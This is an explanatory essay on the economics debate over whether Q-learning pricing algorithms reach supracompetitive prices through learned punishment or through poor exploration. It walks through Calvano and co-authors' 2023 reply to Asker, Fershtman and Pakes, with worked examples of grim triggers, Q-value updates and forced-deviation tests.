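# Is price collusion by Q-learning algorithms genuine or spurious? The 2023 reply by Calvano and co-authors

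## How Q-learning algorithms set prices, and what counts as collusion

Algorithmic collusion occurs when competing sellers' pricing programs keep prices above the competitive level without being instructed to and without the sellers communicating. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) reported that simple learning programs do this in computer simulations and sustain the high prices by punishing price cuts. Critics, including the economists John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes, answered that similar programs also reach high prices in markets where collusion is impossible, so the cause may be poor learning. Calvano, Calzolari and the same two colleagues replied in a short note, *Algorithmic collusion: Genuine or spurious?* (2023). They call collusion genuine when the programs avoid undercutting because rivals would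 retaliate, and spurious when the programs merely miss a chance to earn more by undercutting.

### Price competition and the definition of collusion

In a simple example, two sellers offer an identical good that costs each of them 1 per unit. Buyers want one unit in total per period and will pay at most 2 (the reservation price). They go to the cheaper seller and split evenly if the prices are equal. If both sellers charge 1.80, either could charge 1.79 and have the whole market instead of half of it. The same incentive exists at any shared price above cost, so sellers who meet only once end up charging 1. Economists call this the one-shot or Bertrand equilibrium, where neither seller can gain by changing its price alone. If the two products differ a little, a slightly more expensive seller keeps some of its buyers, and the equilibrium price is above cost. In either case, a "supracompetitive"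 price is one above the equilibrium price.

Both sellers would be better off at 2, the monopoly price, where each earns (2 − 1) × 1/2 = 1/2 per period. But a seller who charges just under 2 earns almost 1. When the same sellers meet again and again, a threat can remove the temptation. Suppose each follows this rule: charge 2 if both charged 2 last period, otherwise charge 1. Game theorists call it a grim trigger, because a single price cut ends the high prices for good. Write δ for the discount factor, the weight a seller puts on next period's profit relative to today's. Keeping to the rule is worth

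1/2 + δ/2 + δ²/2 + … = 1 / [2(1 − δ)],

while undercutting is worth about 1 today and nothing afterwards. The threat therefore works only if 1 / [2(1 − δ)] is at least 1, which means δ of at least 1/2. At δ = 0.95 a seller compares 10 with 1 and stays put. At δ = 0.3 it compares about 0.71 with 1 and undercuts. The threat is also credible, since once both sellers charge 1 neither gains by charging anything else. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove the general version for repeated pricing games: grim-trigger rules are an equilibrium, after a price cut as well as before it, under a standard condition on δ.

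The rule also requires memory. A seller that cannot base its price on last period's prices charges the same whatever its rival did. Undercutting then goes unpunished, so no δ, however close to 1, can support a price of 2. Algorithms without memory and algorithms with δ near 0 have therefore become the standard test cases in this dispute. If they still charge high prices, the threat of punishment cannot be the cause.

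Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, defines collusion by the link between a firm's price today and its rivals' prices tomorrow. Firms collude when they use strategies that reward a firm for keeping to the high price and punish it for departing from it. High prices alone are not collusion, since sellers could, for instance, charge supracompetitive prices because they had lobbied a government into imposing a price floor. The punishment can be a short spell of very low prices, as long as it hurts the firm enough and its rivals have an interest in carrying it out.

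Calvano and colleagues adopt this definition partly because they expect firms to quickly drop a program that grossly fails to optimize. They argue that high prices are therefore unlikely to become an antitrust problem unless the programs setting them optimize well. But firms might not notice such a failure. In the example that opens Harrington's article, a manager installs a learning program she does not understand, sees profits rise, and keeps it.

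The other reason is an awkward earlier result from Waltman and Kaymak (2008). In *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model*, they simulated firms that choose quantities instead of prices (a Cournot market, in which restricting output raises the price). The firms generally learned to restrict output, and Waltman and Kaymak called this collusion, even in settings with no punishment mechanism. Calvano and colleagues point out that output fell even further when the algorithms were myopic and had no memory of past actions, the reverse of what a theory of punishment predicts. They suspected that the algorithms had failed to learn the best strategy. In the 2023 note they go further and call the result spurious, blaming exploration that fades too fast for the algorithms to learn properly.

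### How Q-learning works

Q-learning is a trial-and-error method from computer science. The algorithm keeps a table with one number, the Q-value, for each price in each situation: its current estimate of the present and future profit from charging that price there. After each period it revises the entry it has just used:

new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, p′)]

Here s is the situation the algorithm was in (the "state"), p is the price it charged, and π is the profit it earned. The next state is s′, and max Q(s′, p′) is the highest Q-value among the prices p′ available there. The bracket adds today's profit to the best current estimate of later profits, discounted by δ. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one new experience moves the old estimate. An algorithm without memory has only one state, so its price today cannot affect later profits and the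 δ term can be dropped. In that case, if α = 0.15 and a price with a Q-value of 0.50 earns a profit of 0.90, its new Q-value is 0.85 × 0.50 + 0.15 × 0.90 = 0.56.

A Q-learning algorithm has to explore, because if it always charged the price with the highest Q-value, it could settle on 1.80 without ever trying 1.79. Under random exploration (the "ε-greedy" rule), it charges a random price with probability ε and otherwise the price with the highest Q-value, and ε usually shrinks over time. Under optimistic initialization, the programmer sets all the starting Q-values above any attainable profit. Trying a price then lowers its Q-value, so the algorithm switches to another price whose Q-value is now the highest. The critics' simulations got stuck at high prices with this method.

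The algorithm can also update in two ways. *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2021), the first version of the reply, calls updating asynchronous when the algorithm revises only the entry for the price it charged, as in the equation above. Under synchronous updating, the algorithm also revises entries for prices it did not charge. To do this, it needs enough prior knowledge of the market to estimate what those prices would have earned.

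Q-learning provably finds the best strategy for a single learner in a stable environment. *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-agent Q-learning* (Waltman and Kaymak, 2006) lists the conditions for this proof: profits and the next situation may depend only on the present situation and the action, the algorithm must keep trying every action in every situation, and the learning rate must fall in a suitable way. A rival that is also learning breaks the first condition. Suppose one algorithm tries 1.60 many times while its rival is still charging random prices. Its Q-value for 1.60 then reflects profits against a random opponent, and is out of date once the rival settles at 1.50. As Chica and colleagues note, much less is known about convergence with several learners.

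Two Q-learning algorithms can settle on strategies that are not best replies to each other, even though each then faces a fixed opponent, as the proof assumes. Waltman and Kaymak showed this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Their players had no memory, a learning rate of 1 and almost no exploration, and tried actions with higher Q-values more often. Play converges to mutual cooperation if each player gains more than twice as much from it, relative to mutual defection, as a lone cooperator loses. This outcome is not an equilibrium, so once algorithms have settled, one still has to check whether their strategies are best replies.

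### The 2020 experiment

That is how Calvano and colleagues proceeded. Their sellers offer slightly different products, and a standard "logit" formula gives the demand for product 1 (product 2 is symmetric):

q₁ = exp[(a₁ − p₁)/μ] / (exp[(a₁ − p₁)/μ] + exp[(a₂ − p₂)/μ] + exp[a₀/μ])

Here a₁ and a₂ stand for the products' quality, a₀ for the appeal of buying nothing, and μ for how different buyers find the products. In the baseline, both sellers have a unit cost of 1 and a quality of 2, with a₀ = 0 and μ = 1/4. The one-shot equilibrium price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is a little over 1.9. The algorithms choose among 15 evenly spaced prices from 1.43 to 1.97. They have a one-period memory, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 situations and 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries in each table. The discount factor is 0.95, far above the minimum of roughly 0.4 at which a grim trigger could sustain the monopoly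 price in this market.

Updating is asynchronous and exploration is random, with ε = e^(−βt) in period t. Exploration fades at rate β, so a smaller β means more exploration. The starting Q-values are what each price would earn against a rival that chose at random. Calvano and co-authors simulated every combination of 100 values of α and 100 of β, running 1,000 sessions for each. They closely examined one setting, with α = 0.15 and β = 4 × 10⁻⁶, which gives each table entry about 20 visits from random exploration alone. A session ended when neither algorithm's preferred price had changed in any of the 225 situations for 100,000 periods in a row.

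They measured the outcome by the profit gain,

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 at the one-shot equilibrium and 1 at full monopoly. Across the whole grid Δ lay between 70 and 90 percent, so the high profits did not hinge on a lucky choice of α and β. For the setting they examined closely, Calvano and colleagues give a Δ of about 0.85 in the online appendix. With three sellers Δ fell to 64 percent and with four to 56 percent.

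The check on the strategies gave a more mixed result. In about half the sessions, each algorithm had learned a best reply to the other in the situations that arose. In the other half, at least one could have earned more with a different strategy, though the average loss over all sessions was only 0.2 percent of the attainable payoff. Calvano and colleagues attribute many of these misses to the coarse price grid, which may not include the ideal price. In situations that did not arise in settled play, the algorithms very rarely had best replies throughout. Both charged the same constant price in only 28 percent of sessions; in the rest they settled on two different prices or moved through a cycle of prices.

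The algorithms learned slowly. The appendix reports convergence after 400,000 periods with limited exploration and several million with extensive exploration. If a period lasted a few minutes, that would take years in a real market. Calvano and co-authors reply that prices begin to rise much earlier, and that firms could do part of the training offline. But when they paired trained algorithms with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85 to about 20 percent before recovering, so most of what an algorithm had learned was specific to its old rival.

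### The forced-deviation test

High profits and small losses could still have several explanations. To see what happens when a seller undercuts its rival, the authors made one algorithm in each trained pair cut its price once.

In period 0 both algorithms charge the prices they have settled on. In period 1 the experimenters override one of them and set the price that earns it the most that period, given the rival's usual price. The rival's price depends on what happened in period 0, so it is still high, and the undercutting seller makes an extra profit. In period 2 both algorithms follow their learned strategies again and react to the period 1 prices. The rival cuts its price by about 13 percent on average, and the algorithm that undercut also keeps its price low. Both prices then climb back, and the punishment is over after five or six periods. According to the appendix, the lost profits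 outweigh the one-period gain in about 94 percent of cases (the main text has "more than 95 percent").

For example, when both algorithms had settled on 1.78, the most common shared price, the rival responded to a price cut of any size by lowering its own price to about 1.54. The algorithm that had undercut then set its price just above that level, so it raised its price after a deep cut and lowered it further after a shallow one. Undercutting reduced its discounted profits by 3 to 4 percent.

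Two details suggest that the punishment is real. First, the algorithm that undercut kept its price low in period 2, although its rival had still charged the high price in period 1. If it reacted only to its rival, nothing would have kept its price low, so it must be reacting to its own price cut as well. Calvano and Calzolari call this "a distinctive sign of genuine collusion" in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion*, a post on the University of Oxford law faculty's blog. Second, after a small cut, both prices fall below the level of the cut before they recover. Nothing would push them further away first if the system were only drifting back to its resting point.

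The punishment is milder than a grim trigger. Even the lowest prices stay well above the one-shot equilibrium, and in the typical session cooperation always resumes. Calvano and colleagues never observed grim triggers, and their explanation is persuasive. While both algorithms are still exploring, one of them will eventually cut its price by accident. A pair using grim triggers would then be stuck at low prices until both happened to experiment at the same time.

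If the threat of punishment keeps prices high, prices should fall when punishment cannot work. Without memory, the profit gain was under 20 percent. With memory but a lower δ, it declined smoothly from over 80 percent to 16 percent at δ = 0.35, and up to 12 points of that remaining gain could come from the price grid, which does not contain the exact competitive price. Below 0.35, the gain rose slightly, though in theory it should have stayed at its minimum. Calvano and co-authors attribute this rise to the learning process, not to punishment. A lower δ gives each new profit more weight relative to the old estimate, and updating too quickly impedes learning while exploration is extensive.

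## The case that the high prices come from poor learning

Removing the algorithms' memory cut profits sharply in the 2020 experiment, but it does not do so in every market. In *Artificial Intelligence and Pricing* (2021), Asker, Fershtman and Pakes reported a market where algorithms that could not punish each other often settled close to the monopoly price. They later published a five-page version, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (2022), and a full version, *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (2023).

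They criticize asynchronous updating, which much of the research on algorithmic pricing uses. They point out that it ignores information even a simple shopkeeper would use, since sales at one price give some indication of what sales would have been at another. Perfect synchronous updating is the other extreme, where the estimates for the prices not charged are exact. They expect real pricing programs to fall between the two.

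### A market in which collusion is impossible

Two sellers offer an identical good under the same rules as in the earlier example, but each unit costs them 2 and buyers pay at most 10. The monopoly price is therefore 10, and the most a seller can earn in one period is 8. The algorithms choose among 100 evenly spaced prices, and on this grid the one-shot equilibrium price is 2.03 or 2.13. The algorithms have no memory and δ is 0, so both standard conditions for ruling out punishment hold.

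The learning rate α is 0.1, and the only exploration comes from optimistic initialization. Every starting Q-value is a random number between 10 and 20.

Asker and colleagues ran 100 simulations that differed only in these starting values. With asynchronous updating, the median final price was 8.34 and the lowest 5.06. Prices tended to rise during learning, away from the equilibrium, and the last run settled after about 4,600 periods. With perfect synchronous updating, all 100 runs ended at 2.13 after about 105 periods.

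They also tried a rule that needs much less information. The algorithm knows its own cost and how much it sold, and it knows that demand slopes downward, but it does not see the rival's price. Suppose it sells half a unit at 6. At 9 it would have sold half a unit at most, for a profit of no more than 3.5. If the Q-value for 9 is still 12, the algorithm moves it down towards 3.5. With this rule the median final price was 2.13 and the highest 3.84. (In the 2021 version the highest was 2.23.)

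This knowledge does not lead algorithms that already share a high price to lower it. If both charge 8 and sell half a unit each, they can infer only that 7.90 would also have sold at least half a unit. That guarantees a profit of just 2.95, less than the 3 they already earn. The rule works earlier, by lowering the Q-values of high prices before the algorithms can settle on them.

### How the algorithms get stuck

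At a shared price of 8, each seller earns (8 − 2) × 1/2 = 3. Either could charge 7.90, take the whole market and earn 5.90. With no future profits at stake, each seller should undercut the other.

But the algorithm has tried 7.90 before, when its rival was charging less, and sold nothing. With α = 0.1, each period of zero profit multiplies the Q-value by 0.9. If the Q-value for 7.90 started at 15, after 16 such periods it is 15 × 0.9¹⁶, or about 2.8. This is below the 3 that the algorithm earns at 8, so it never tries 7.90 again. Under asynchronous updating, the entry therefore stays at 2.8, although the rival has since raised its price to 8 and the true value is now 5.90.

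A shared price p holds once its Q-value is the highest in both tables and the profit from sharing the market, (p − 2)/2, is at least as large as every other Q-value. This also explains why the algorithms get stuck more often at high prices than at low ones. All the Q-values start at 10 or more and have to come down. A shared price of 10 can hold as soon as the other Q-values are below 4, while a shared price of 3 can hold only when they are below 0.5. The algorithms will usually have settled on a high price before then.

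Asker and colleagues trace one run. For more than a thousand periods, every price that seller 1 charged earned less than its Q-value. A price first earned more than its Q-value in period 1,119. The two sellers then matched prices by chance 22 times before a match lasted, at 8.89 in period 1,645. Each seller now earned about 3.4, though a price one step lower would have earned about 6.8. In a run with perfect synchronous updating, the sellers instead undercut each other on and off and reached 2.13 by period 70.

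Asker and colleagues also prove a proposition about where algorithms with δ = 0 can come to rest:

- With perfect synchronous updating, two algorithms that charge one-shot equilibrium prices keep charging them, and they cannot come to rest at any other prices. If one seller had a better reply, its Q-value would move towards the higher profit every period and eventually overtake the rest.
- With asynchronous updating, the algorithms can come to rest at any price on the grid with positive probability, provided the starting Q-values vary enough.

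The proposition does not depend on the shape of demand or on whether the algorithms have memory. Its second half establishes only a positive probability, which can be tiny. The proof also relies on starting values that let a price hold from the first period. In the simulations, no starting value is below 10, while a shared price earns at most 4, so the Q-values must first fall. The evidence that the algorithms usually end up at high prices comes from the simulations.

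### Other markets

The problem shrinks as sellers are added. In 1,000 runs for each number of sellers, the share that ended above the equilibrium price was 100 percent with two sellers, 71.5 percent with three, 19.9 percent with four and 0.1 percent with ten. A run ends this way only if every seller has rejected every better price at the same time, which is less likely with more sellers. The share falls much more slowly when the products differ. With logit demand, as in the 2020 experiment, 66.6 percent of runs with five sellers still ended above equilibrium. Knowing that demand slopes downward also helps less when the products differ. With two sellers, the median price was 2.89, against an equilibrium of 2.53, but the highest was 9.60.

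Some asynchronous runs with logit demand ended above the monopoly price. This also happened when Asker and colleagues had the sellers choose quantities, as Waltman and Kaymak had done. Final prices in that market ranged from 5.24 to 6.42, compared with an equilibrium price of 4.67 and a monopoly price of 6. Prices above the monopoly level are perhaps the clearest sign of poor learning in their results, since even a perfect cartel would earn less by charging them.

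### Adding random exploration

An obvious remedy is to make the algorithms try more prices. Asker and colleagues kept the optimistic starting values and added random exploration, with probability ε = 1/k^(1/θ) in period k. A larger θ means more exploration. After 10,000 periods they switched it off and let prices settle. They ran 100 simulations for each of ten values of θ, including these four:

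| θ | ε in period 10,000 | Fewest tries of any price | Lowest final price | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 14 | 5.36 | 8.03 | 10.00 |
| 4 | 10% | 24 | 2.73 | 6.27 | 10.00 |
| 7 | 27% | 37 | 2.13 | 4.65 | 10.00 |
| 10 | 40% | 48 | 2.13 | 4.15 | 10.00 |

Asker and colleagues conclude that exploration reduces the markup but does not remove it. They also doubt that firms would accept so much exploration, since every random price in a real market can cost them money.

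The reduction is large, though. The median falls from about three quarters of the way between the competitive and the monopoly price to about one quarter, which is not far above the profit gain of memoryless algorithms in the 2020 experiment. Every run also had optimistic starting values, so the table does not isolate the effect of random exploration. Calvano and colleagues later attributed the reduction to those starting values.

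### Memory and concern for the future

Asker and colleagues tested how much the memory and high δ of the 2020 experiment add to prices by comparing three versions of their own asynchronous algorithm. They used a coarser grid of 25 prices, on which the highest equilibrium price is 2.51. The median final price was 8.34 without memory, 8.75 with memory but δ = 0, and 10 with memory and δ = 0.95. Since punishment cannot explain the 8.75, they infer that much of the markup would occur without any punishment scheme. Based on the medians, that share is about five sixths.

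This shows that a high price is poor evidence of collusion, but not why the algorithms with δ = 0.95 charge 10. They learn different Q-values from the algorithms with δ = 0, and could reach a similar price for a different reason.

Asker and colleagues accept that strategies resembling punishment can arise when δ is positive. With δ = 0.95, even perfect synchronous updating produced a median price of 6.25 and no price below 5.01. Synchronous updating uses the exact profit that undercutting would have earned today. But the algorithm's estimate of later profits depends on Q-values for a situation that settled play never reaches, so these Q-values may be badly wrong. If they are low enough, undercutting looks unprofitable.

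Suppose an experimenter forces one algorithm to undercut. The rival is then in a situation where a low price may have the highest Q-value. If it does, the rival also charges a low price, and both may keep their prices low. To an observer, this looks like a grim trigger. The 2021 version describes such strategies as "a result of random draws, not purposeful behavior". By 2023 the wording had softened to "partly a function of random draws".

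They also ran their own forced-deviation test and show two examples. Both pairs of sellers had settled at a price of 10 before one seller cut its price by a single step. The rival's price jumped around for 20 to 30 periods, then became constant in one example and kept oscillating in the other. This is very different from the quick, orderly return to high prices in the 2020 experiment, but two examples are too few to establish what is typical.

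### Would firms keep such algorithms?

Calvano and colleagues expected firms to drop a program that grossly fails to optimize, but Asker and colleagues give a reason why they might not. When they paired an asynchronous algorithm with a perfect synchronous one in the baseline market, both ended at a price of 2.13. If a firm switches to the synchronous algorithm while its rival stays asynchronous, its price therefore ends up far lower than if both were asynchronous. If its rival already uses the synchronous algorithm, the firm loses nothing by staying asynchronous. Both firms may therefore choose asynchronous updating without any agreement between them, which is a problem for competition law because a cartel case normally requires an agreement.

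However, the comparison covers only final prices, and the mixed pairs took about 950 periods to settle. A firm whose rival is stuck at a price of 8 could take the whole market by charging 7.90 until the rival's program reacts, and the profit from doing so could outweigh the loss from lower prices later.

High prices may also fall when an algorithm faces a new partner. Asker and colleagues tested this with algorithms that had memory, a δ of 0.95 and random exploration during training. Asynchronous pairs that had trained together charged 9.08 on average. When algorithms from different training runs were matched and played without further learning, the average price over the first 10,000 periods was about 4.7. With further learning, it was between 4.8 and 6.3, depending on the demand and the starting point. Calvano and colleagues had seen a similar drop with new partners. Because of this drop,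 Asker and colleagues caution against treating settled prices in simulations as forecasts for real markets. The same caution applies to their own price of 8.34.

### Algorithms that trade stored electricity

Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, simulate a more complicated market, in which a small number of independent learning algorithms buy and sell a storable good, with batteries as the application. The algorithms' only inputs are past market prices and their own payoffs, yet they quickly reach decisions that look collusive. Abada and Lambin call this "seeming" collusion and argue that it, too, could come from imperfect exploration rather than from algorithms that are too sophisticated. Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024) develop this explanation in *Collusion by mistake*.

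"Could" is the right word because these algorithms can respond to past market prices, so the design does not rule out retaliation as δ = 0 does. Abada and Lambin changed their description over time. An early conference summary, *Algorithms in Power Markets*, refers to collusive outcomes without the qualifier "seeming".

The summary also describes Abada and Lambin's search for a remedy. Each Q-learning algorithm runs a fleet of batteries for many households. Abada and Lambin first added another player to the market, possibly a regulator, whose goal was to maximize the benefit to society or to keep excess profits down. To their surprise, it made no significant difference. Two other measures, both proposed in the 2023 article, did better. One was decentralized learning, which gives each small producer its own independent algorithm so that no single program controls a large fleet. The other was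 intervention during learning, which lets a regulated company, such as the transmission grid operator, trade in the market while the algorithms are still learning and steer them away from collusion. Abada and Lambin concede in the summary that neither may be easy to put into practice.

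## The 2023 reply: random exploration and learned punishment

The reply responds to Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, who found that asynchronous updating kept prices high in their market without any threat of punishment. Most earlier studies of algorithmic pricing had used the same method, so readers might suspect that all the collusion reported so far was spurious. Calvano and colleagues set out to explain why it was not in a first draft dated July 2021. That draft mentions Abada and Lambin only in a footnote, as one of several other teams that had used asynchronous algorithms, and the 2023 note does not cite them. But Abada and Lambin also blame imperfect exploration, so the reply bears on their argument too.

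Calvano and co-authors concede in both versions that algorithms can reach high prices without colluding. In the draft, they attribute this to how the critics' algorithms explore, not to asynchronous updating itself. In the published note, they say only that optimistic initialization "seems" to be the cause.

### Two ways of exploring the same market

Calvano and colleagues compare the two modes of exploration in the market from the grim-trigger example, with identical goods, a unit cost of 1 and a reservation price of 2. This market is the limit of their 2020 demand formula as product differences shrink to zero, so they could reuse their old code. The algorithms choose among 15 evenly spaced prices, two of which are below cost. The lowest price above cost is about 1.07. If the grid follows the 2020 rule, it runs from 0.90 to 2.10, and the highest price at which anyone buys is 1.93.

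Under optimistic initialization, the starting Q-values are random numbers that all lie above the true values. Under random exploration, the starting Q-values are the neutral ones from the 2020 study, based on a rival that charges random prices. The learning rate α is 0.3 and the exploration decay β is 4 × 10⁻⁴. Calvano and co-authors averaged the results of 1,000 simulations for each setting.

Without memory, the optimistic algorithms settled on prices far above cost, as in the critics' simulations. With random exploration, prices almost always fell to 1.07 and never ended more than one step higher. Even the exceptions may not be mistakes, because 1.16 is also a one-shot equilibrium on this grid. Each seller earns about 0.079 when both charge 1.16, but would earn 0.071 by undercutting to 1.07. With 100 prices instead of 15, final prices were almost indistinguishable from cost.

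A worked example shows why random exploration helps. Suppose two algorithms without memory share a price of 1.93, where each earns about 0.46. Charging 1.84 would earn 0.84, but earlier periods without sales have left that price with a Q-value of 0.10. An optimistic algorithm never tries 1.84 again, but one that explores at random eventually will. With α = 0.3, the first trial raises the Q-value to 0.32 and the second to 0.48, which is above 0.46, so the algorithm now prefers to undercut.

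Optimistic initialization makes an algorithm try many prices, but mostly early on, while its rival's price is still changing. Calvano and colleagues point out that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in their standard textbook on reinforcement learning, warn against the method in changing environments. They also report, without giving figures, that combining optimistic initialization with random exploration produces intermediate results. More random exploration brings prices closer to cost, as do lower starting values at a given rate of random exploration.

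### Prices at different discount factors

Calvano and co-authors then gave the algorithms a one-period memory, which makes punishment possible. Under optimistic initialization, prices were high even when the discount factor δ was close to 0. Under random exploration, prices were competitive at low δ and rose as δ increased, until the algorithms earned more than 80 percent of the monopoly profit.

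This contrast is the core of the reply. The randomly exploring algorithms compete at low δ, where no threat of punishment can sustain a high price, and charge high prices only as δ rises. If their high prices came from a failure to learn that undercutting is profitable, they should charge high prices at low δ too. The optimistic algorithms charge high prices whether or not a threat could work, so their prices can't be used to tell whether they learned to punish undercutting.

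The contrast is strong evidence but not conclusive, because δ also affects how quickly the algorithms learn. In the 2020 study, Calvano and colleagues estimated the weight of new information, once Q-values have settled, at roughly α(1 − δ). With α = 0.3, this is 0.3 at δ = 0 but 0.015 at δ = 0.95. A patient algorithm therefore learns much more slowly that a price has become profitable, and slow learning could also keep prices high.

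The forced-deviation test addresses this gap. According to the note, algorithms that had explored at random punished price cuts, but optimistic algorithms with no memory or a δ close to 0 did not. Calvano and co-authors state these results in a single paragraph and give no figures for the size of the punishment or the share of price cuts it made unprofitable.

That paragraph leaves out optimistic algorithms with memory and a high δ. The online appendix to the 2020 study reports such a case for the market with slightly different products. Calvano and colleagues set every starting Q-value to 10, more than any strategy could earn there, and switched random exploration off. The profit gain was 98 percent, higher than in their main experiment. After a forced price cut, the rival lowered its own price by 12 percent, and the forced cut was unprofitable in 95 percent of cases. At the time, they praised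 these starting values because they made the algorithms visit the whole table systematically.

Optimistic initialization can therefore produce high prices backed by punishment when δ is high, although it produces high prices without punishment when δ is low. This makes the forced-deviation test weaker evidence on its own, because an algorithm may punish price cuts even if it would have charged a high price without any threat. Only a comparison with low δ can reveal this, and the randomly exploring algorithms pass that test.

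### Sliding between cooperation and defection

To explain why Q-learning gets stuck at all, the note turns to Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*. They study a prisoner's dilemma in which two players have 2 dollars each. A player can keep the money or put it into a pool, which grows by a factor g between 1 and 2 and is then split equally. With g = 1.8, a player earns:

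| | The other pays in | The other keeps the money |
|---|---|---|
| Pays in (cooperates) | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Keeps the money (defects) | 3.8 | 2.0 |

Defecting always earns 0.2 more than cooperating. The Q-learning algorithms have no memory, so they should learn to defect. In simulations with optimistic starting values and a constant ε of 0.1, they learned to defect only when g was low. When g was high, they moved in irregular cycles and cooperated most of the time.

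The players cycle between cooperation and defection. While both cooperate, each occasionally defects at random and earns 3.8, so the Q-value of defecting slowly rises above that of cooperating. One player then switches to defection. The other now earns only 1.8 by cooperating and soon switches too. Both then earn 2.0, and the Q-value of defecting drops quickly because they defect in almost every period. They now cooperate only at random, so the Q-value of cooperating barely changes and still reflects the 3.6 each earned when both cooperated. Cooperating soon has the higher Q-value again, and both players return to it at nearly the same time.

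Banchio and Mantegazza analyze this with a continuous-time approximation, which treats the many small random updates as a smooth flow. When cooperation has the higher Q-value, the flow raises the Q-value of defection. When defection has the higher Q-value, the flow lowers it again. The two Q-values therefore stay equal and "slide" along the boundary between the two choices. The note summarizes this as the algorithms updating the value of defection faster. More exactly, they update the value of whichever action they are currently taking faster, and they become trapped during spells of joint defection.

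For players with identical starting values, Banchio and Mantegazza prove that such a resting point exists only if ε is below

1 − √[(2 − g)/g].

For g = 1.8 the threshold is about two thirds, far more exploration than programmers normally use. The players always learn to defect above this threshold, while the outcome below it depends on the starting values.

Calvano and colleagues add that neutral starting values also lead the players to defect. Banchio and Mantegazza's equations contradict this for g = 1.8 and ε = 0.1. Against a random opponent, cooperating earns 2.7 on average and defecting 2.9. If the Q-values start there (leaving out future profits, which do not matter without memory), both players defect at first and earn about 2. After a few periods, the Q-value of defecting falls below 2.7, both switch to cooperation, and they end up in the same trap. In this game, neutral starting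 values therefore do not ensure defection if random exploration is rare. In the note's simulations, ε starts at 1 and then fades, so the algorithms can learn that undercutting is profitable before exploration becomes rare. This early exploration probably matters as much as the neutral starting values.

Banchio and Mantegazza argue that this linkage between the algorithms' estimates, which they call spontaneous coupling, is a form of collusion because it raises profits much as a punishment scheme would. Under the note's definition, this collusion is spurious because nothing deters either player.

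### Synchronous and actor-critic algorithms

If uneven updating causes the trap, an algorithm that updates all its Q-values at the same speed should escape it. Banchio and Mantegazza prove this for their continuous-time approximation. Their result implies that in the market of Asker and colleagues, such algorithms end at one of the two equilibrium prices, 2.03 or 2.13, as the critics' synchronous algorithms did.

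Calvano and colleagues accept that synchronous updating makes spurious collusion less likely, but object that it is not fully unsupervised learning because the algorithm needs prior knowledge of the market. They also point out that the critics' synchronous algorithms still charged high prices when δ was 0.95, which they count as genuine collusion. Asker and colleagues attribute these prices partly to chance. The note reports no forced-deviation test on these algorithms that could decide between the two explanations.

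Another route is to replace the table of Q-values with two functions trained together, as actor-critic algorithms do. The "critic" estimates how much each price is worth, and the "actor" chooses the price. Both are usually neural networks, so one experience also shifts the estimates for similar prices. Calvano and colleagues note that because prices can vary continuously, there is no boundary between separate actions to slide along. They cite work by Kevin Frick, which they describe as showing that such algorithms learn genuine collusion much faster than Q-learning.

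Frick's results have since become weaker. His master's thesis, *Autonomous Pricing using Policy-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Frick, 2022), which two of the note's authors co-supervised, reported that his algorithms "reliably" cooperated and punished deviations. The current version, *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026), uses the market of the 2020 study and 100 simulations of 50,000 periods each, compared with about a million periods for Q-learning. The average profit gain was about 30 percent, less than the 40 percent that sellers would reach by charging random prices.

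Frick then forced each algorithm to make the most profitable one-period price cut. The cut was unprofitable in 36 percent of cases. This share did not rise with training. It had been 41 percent after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level and there was little to gain from any cut, punished or not. Most of the profitable cuts gained very little, and the median gain across all cases was about 0.003 percent. When the cut was unprofitable, the rival punished it for one period and prices then rose back gradually. Frick therefore shows that algorithms in this market can quickly learn to collude and punish price cuts, but not that they usually do.

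He also mentions another algorithm, proximal policy optimization, which reached profit gains above 80 percent in around 5,000 periods by charging high prices whatever its rival did, without punishment. It too is a modern method that learns a pricing rule directly, so this result weakens the note's suggestion that such methods may avoid spurious collusion.

### How much exploration is enough?

The note compares two modes of exploration, but it gives only one value of β for random exploration from neutral starting values. It does not increase exploration step by step across runs, so it cannot show how much exploration is needed to remove spurious collusion.

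The identical goods may also partly explain the result without memory. In the 2020 appendix, Calvano and colleagues ran memoryless algorithms in the market with slightly different products and let exploration fade four times more slowly, with β = 10⁻⁴. Both algorithms played the one-shot equilibrium in only 27 percent of sessions, though they lost less than 2 percent of the attainable profit. When products differ, a slightly wrong price costs little and is hard to detect. With identical goods, a seller that fails to undercut a high price gives up almost half of what it could earn.

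The runs with memory explore each Q-value far less than the runs without it. With ε = e^(−βt), an algorithm makes about 1/β random moves in total, which is 2,500 at the stated β. Without memory, there are only 15 Q-values, so each gets about 167 random tries. A one-period memory raises the number of Q-values to 3,375, which leaves less than one random try for each on average.

That would be far too little by the standards of the 2020 study. Calvano and colleagues counted the visits to a table entry that random exploration alone would produce, and considered four visits "barely sufficient" for decent learning. This limited β to about 2 × 10⁻⁵. The β in the note is 20 times higher and would give about 0.2 visits.

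The available sources don't show whether the runs with memory used this β. The 2021 draft gives the value in a footnote to the results without memory, and the note gives it once, for random exploration in general. The simulation code that Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) published as *Data and Code for "Artificial intelligence, algorithmic pricing and collusion"* predates both versions and covers only the earlier study. They used different values of β with and without memory in 2020, so they may well have done so again.

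In a situation that an algorithm has never encountered, its Q-values are still the neutral starting values, which on this grid lead it to charge about 1.59. Suppose two such algorithms both charge 1.93 and, in the forced-deviation test, an experimenter makes one of them undercut. If this creates a situation new to both, both would charge about 1.59 in the next period. That would look like punishment, although neither had learned to punish.

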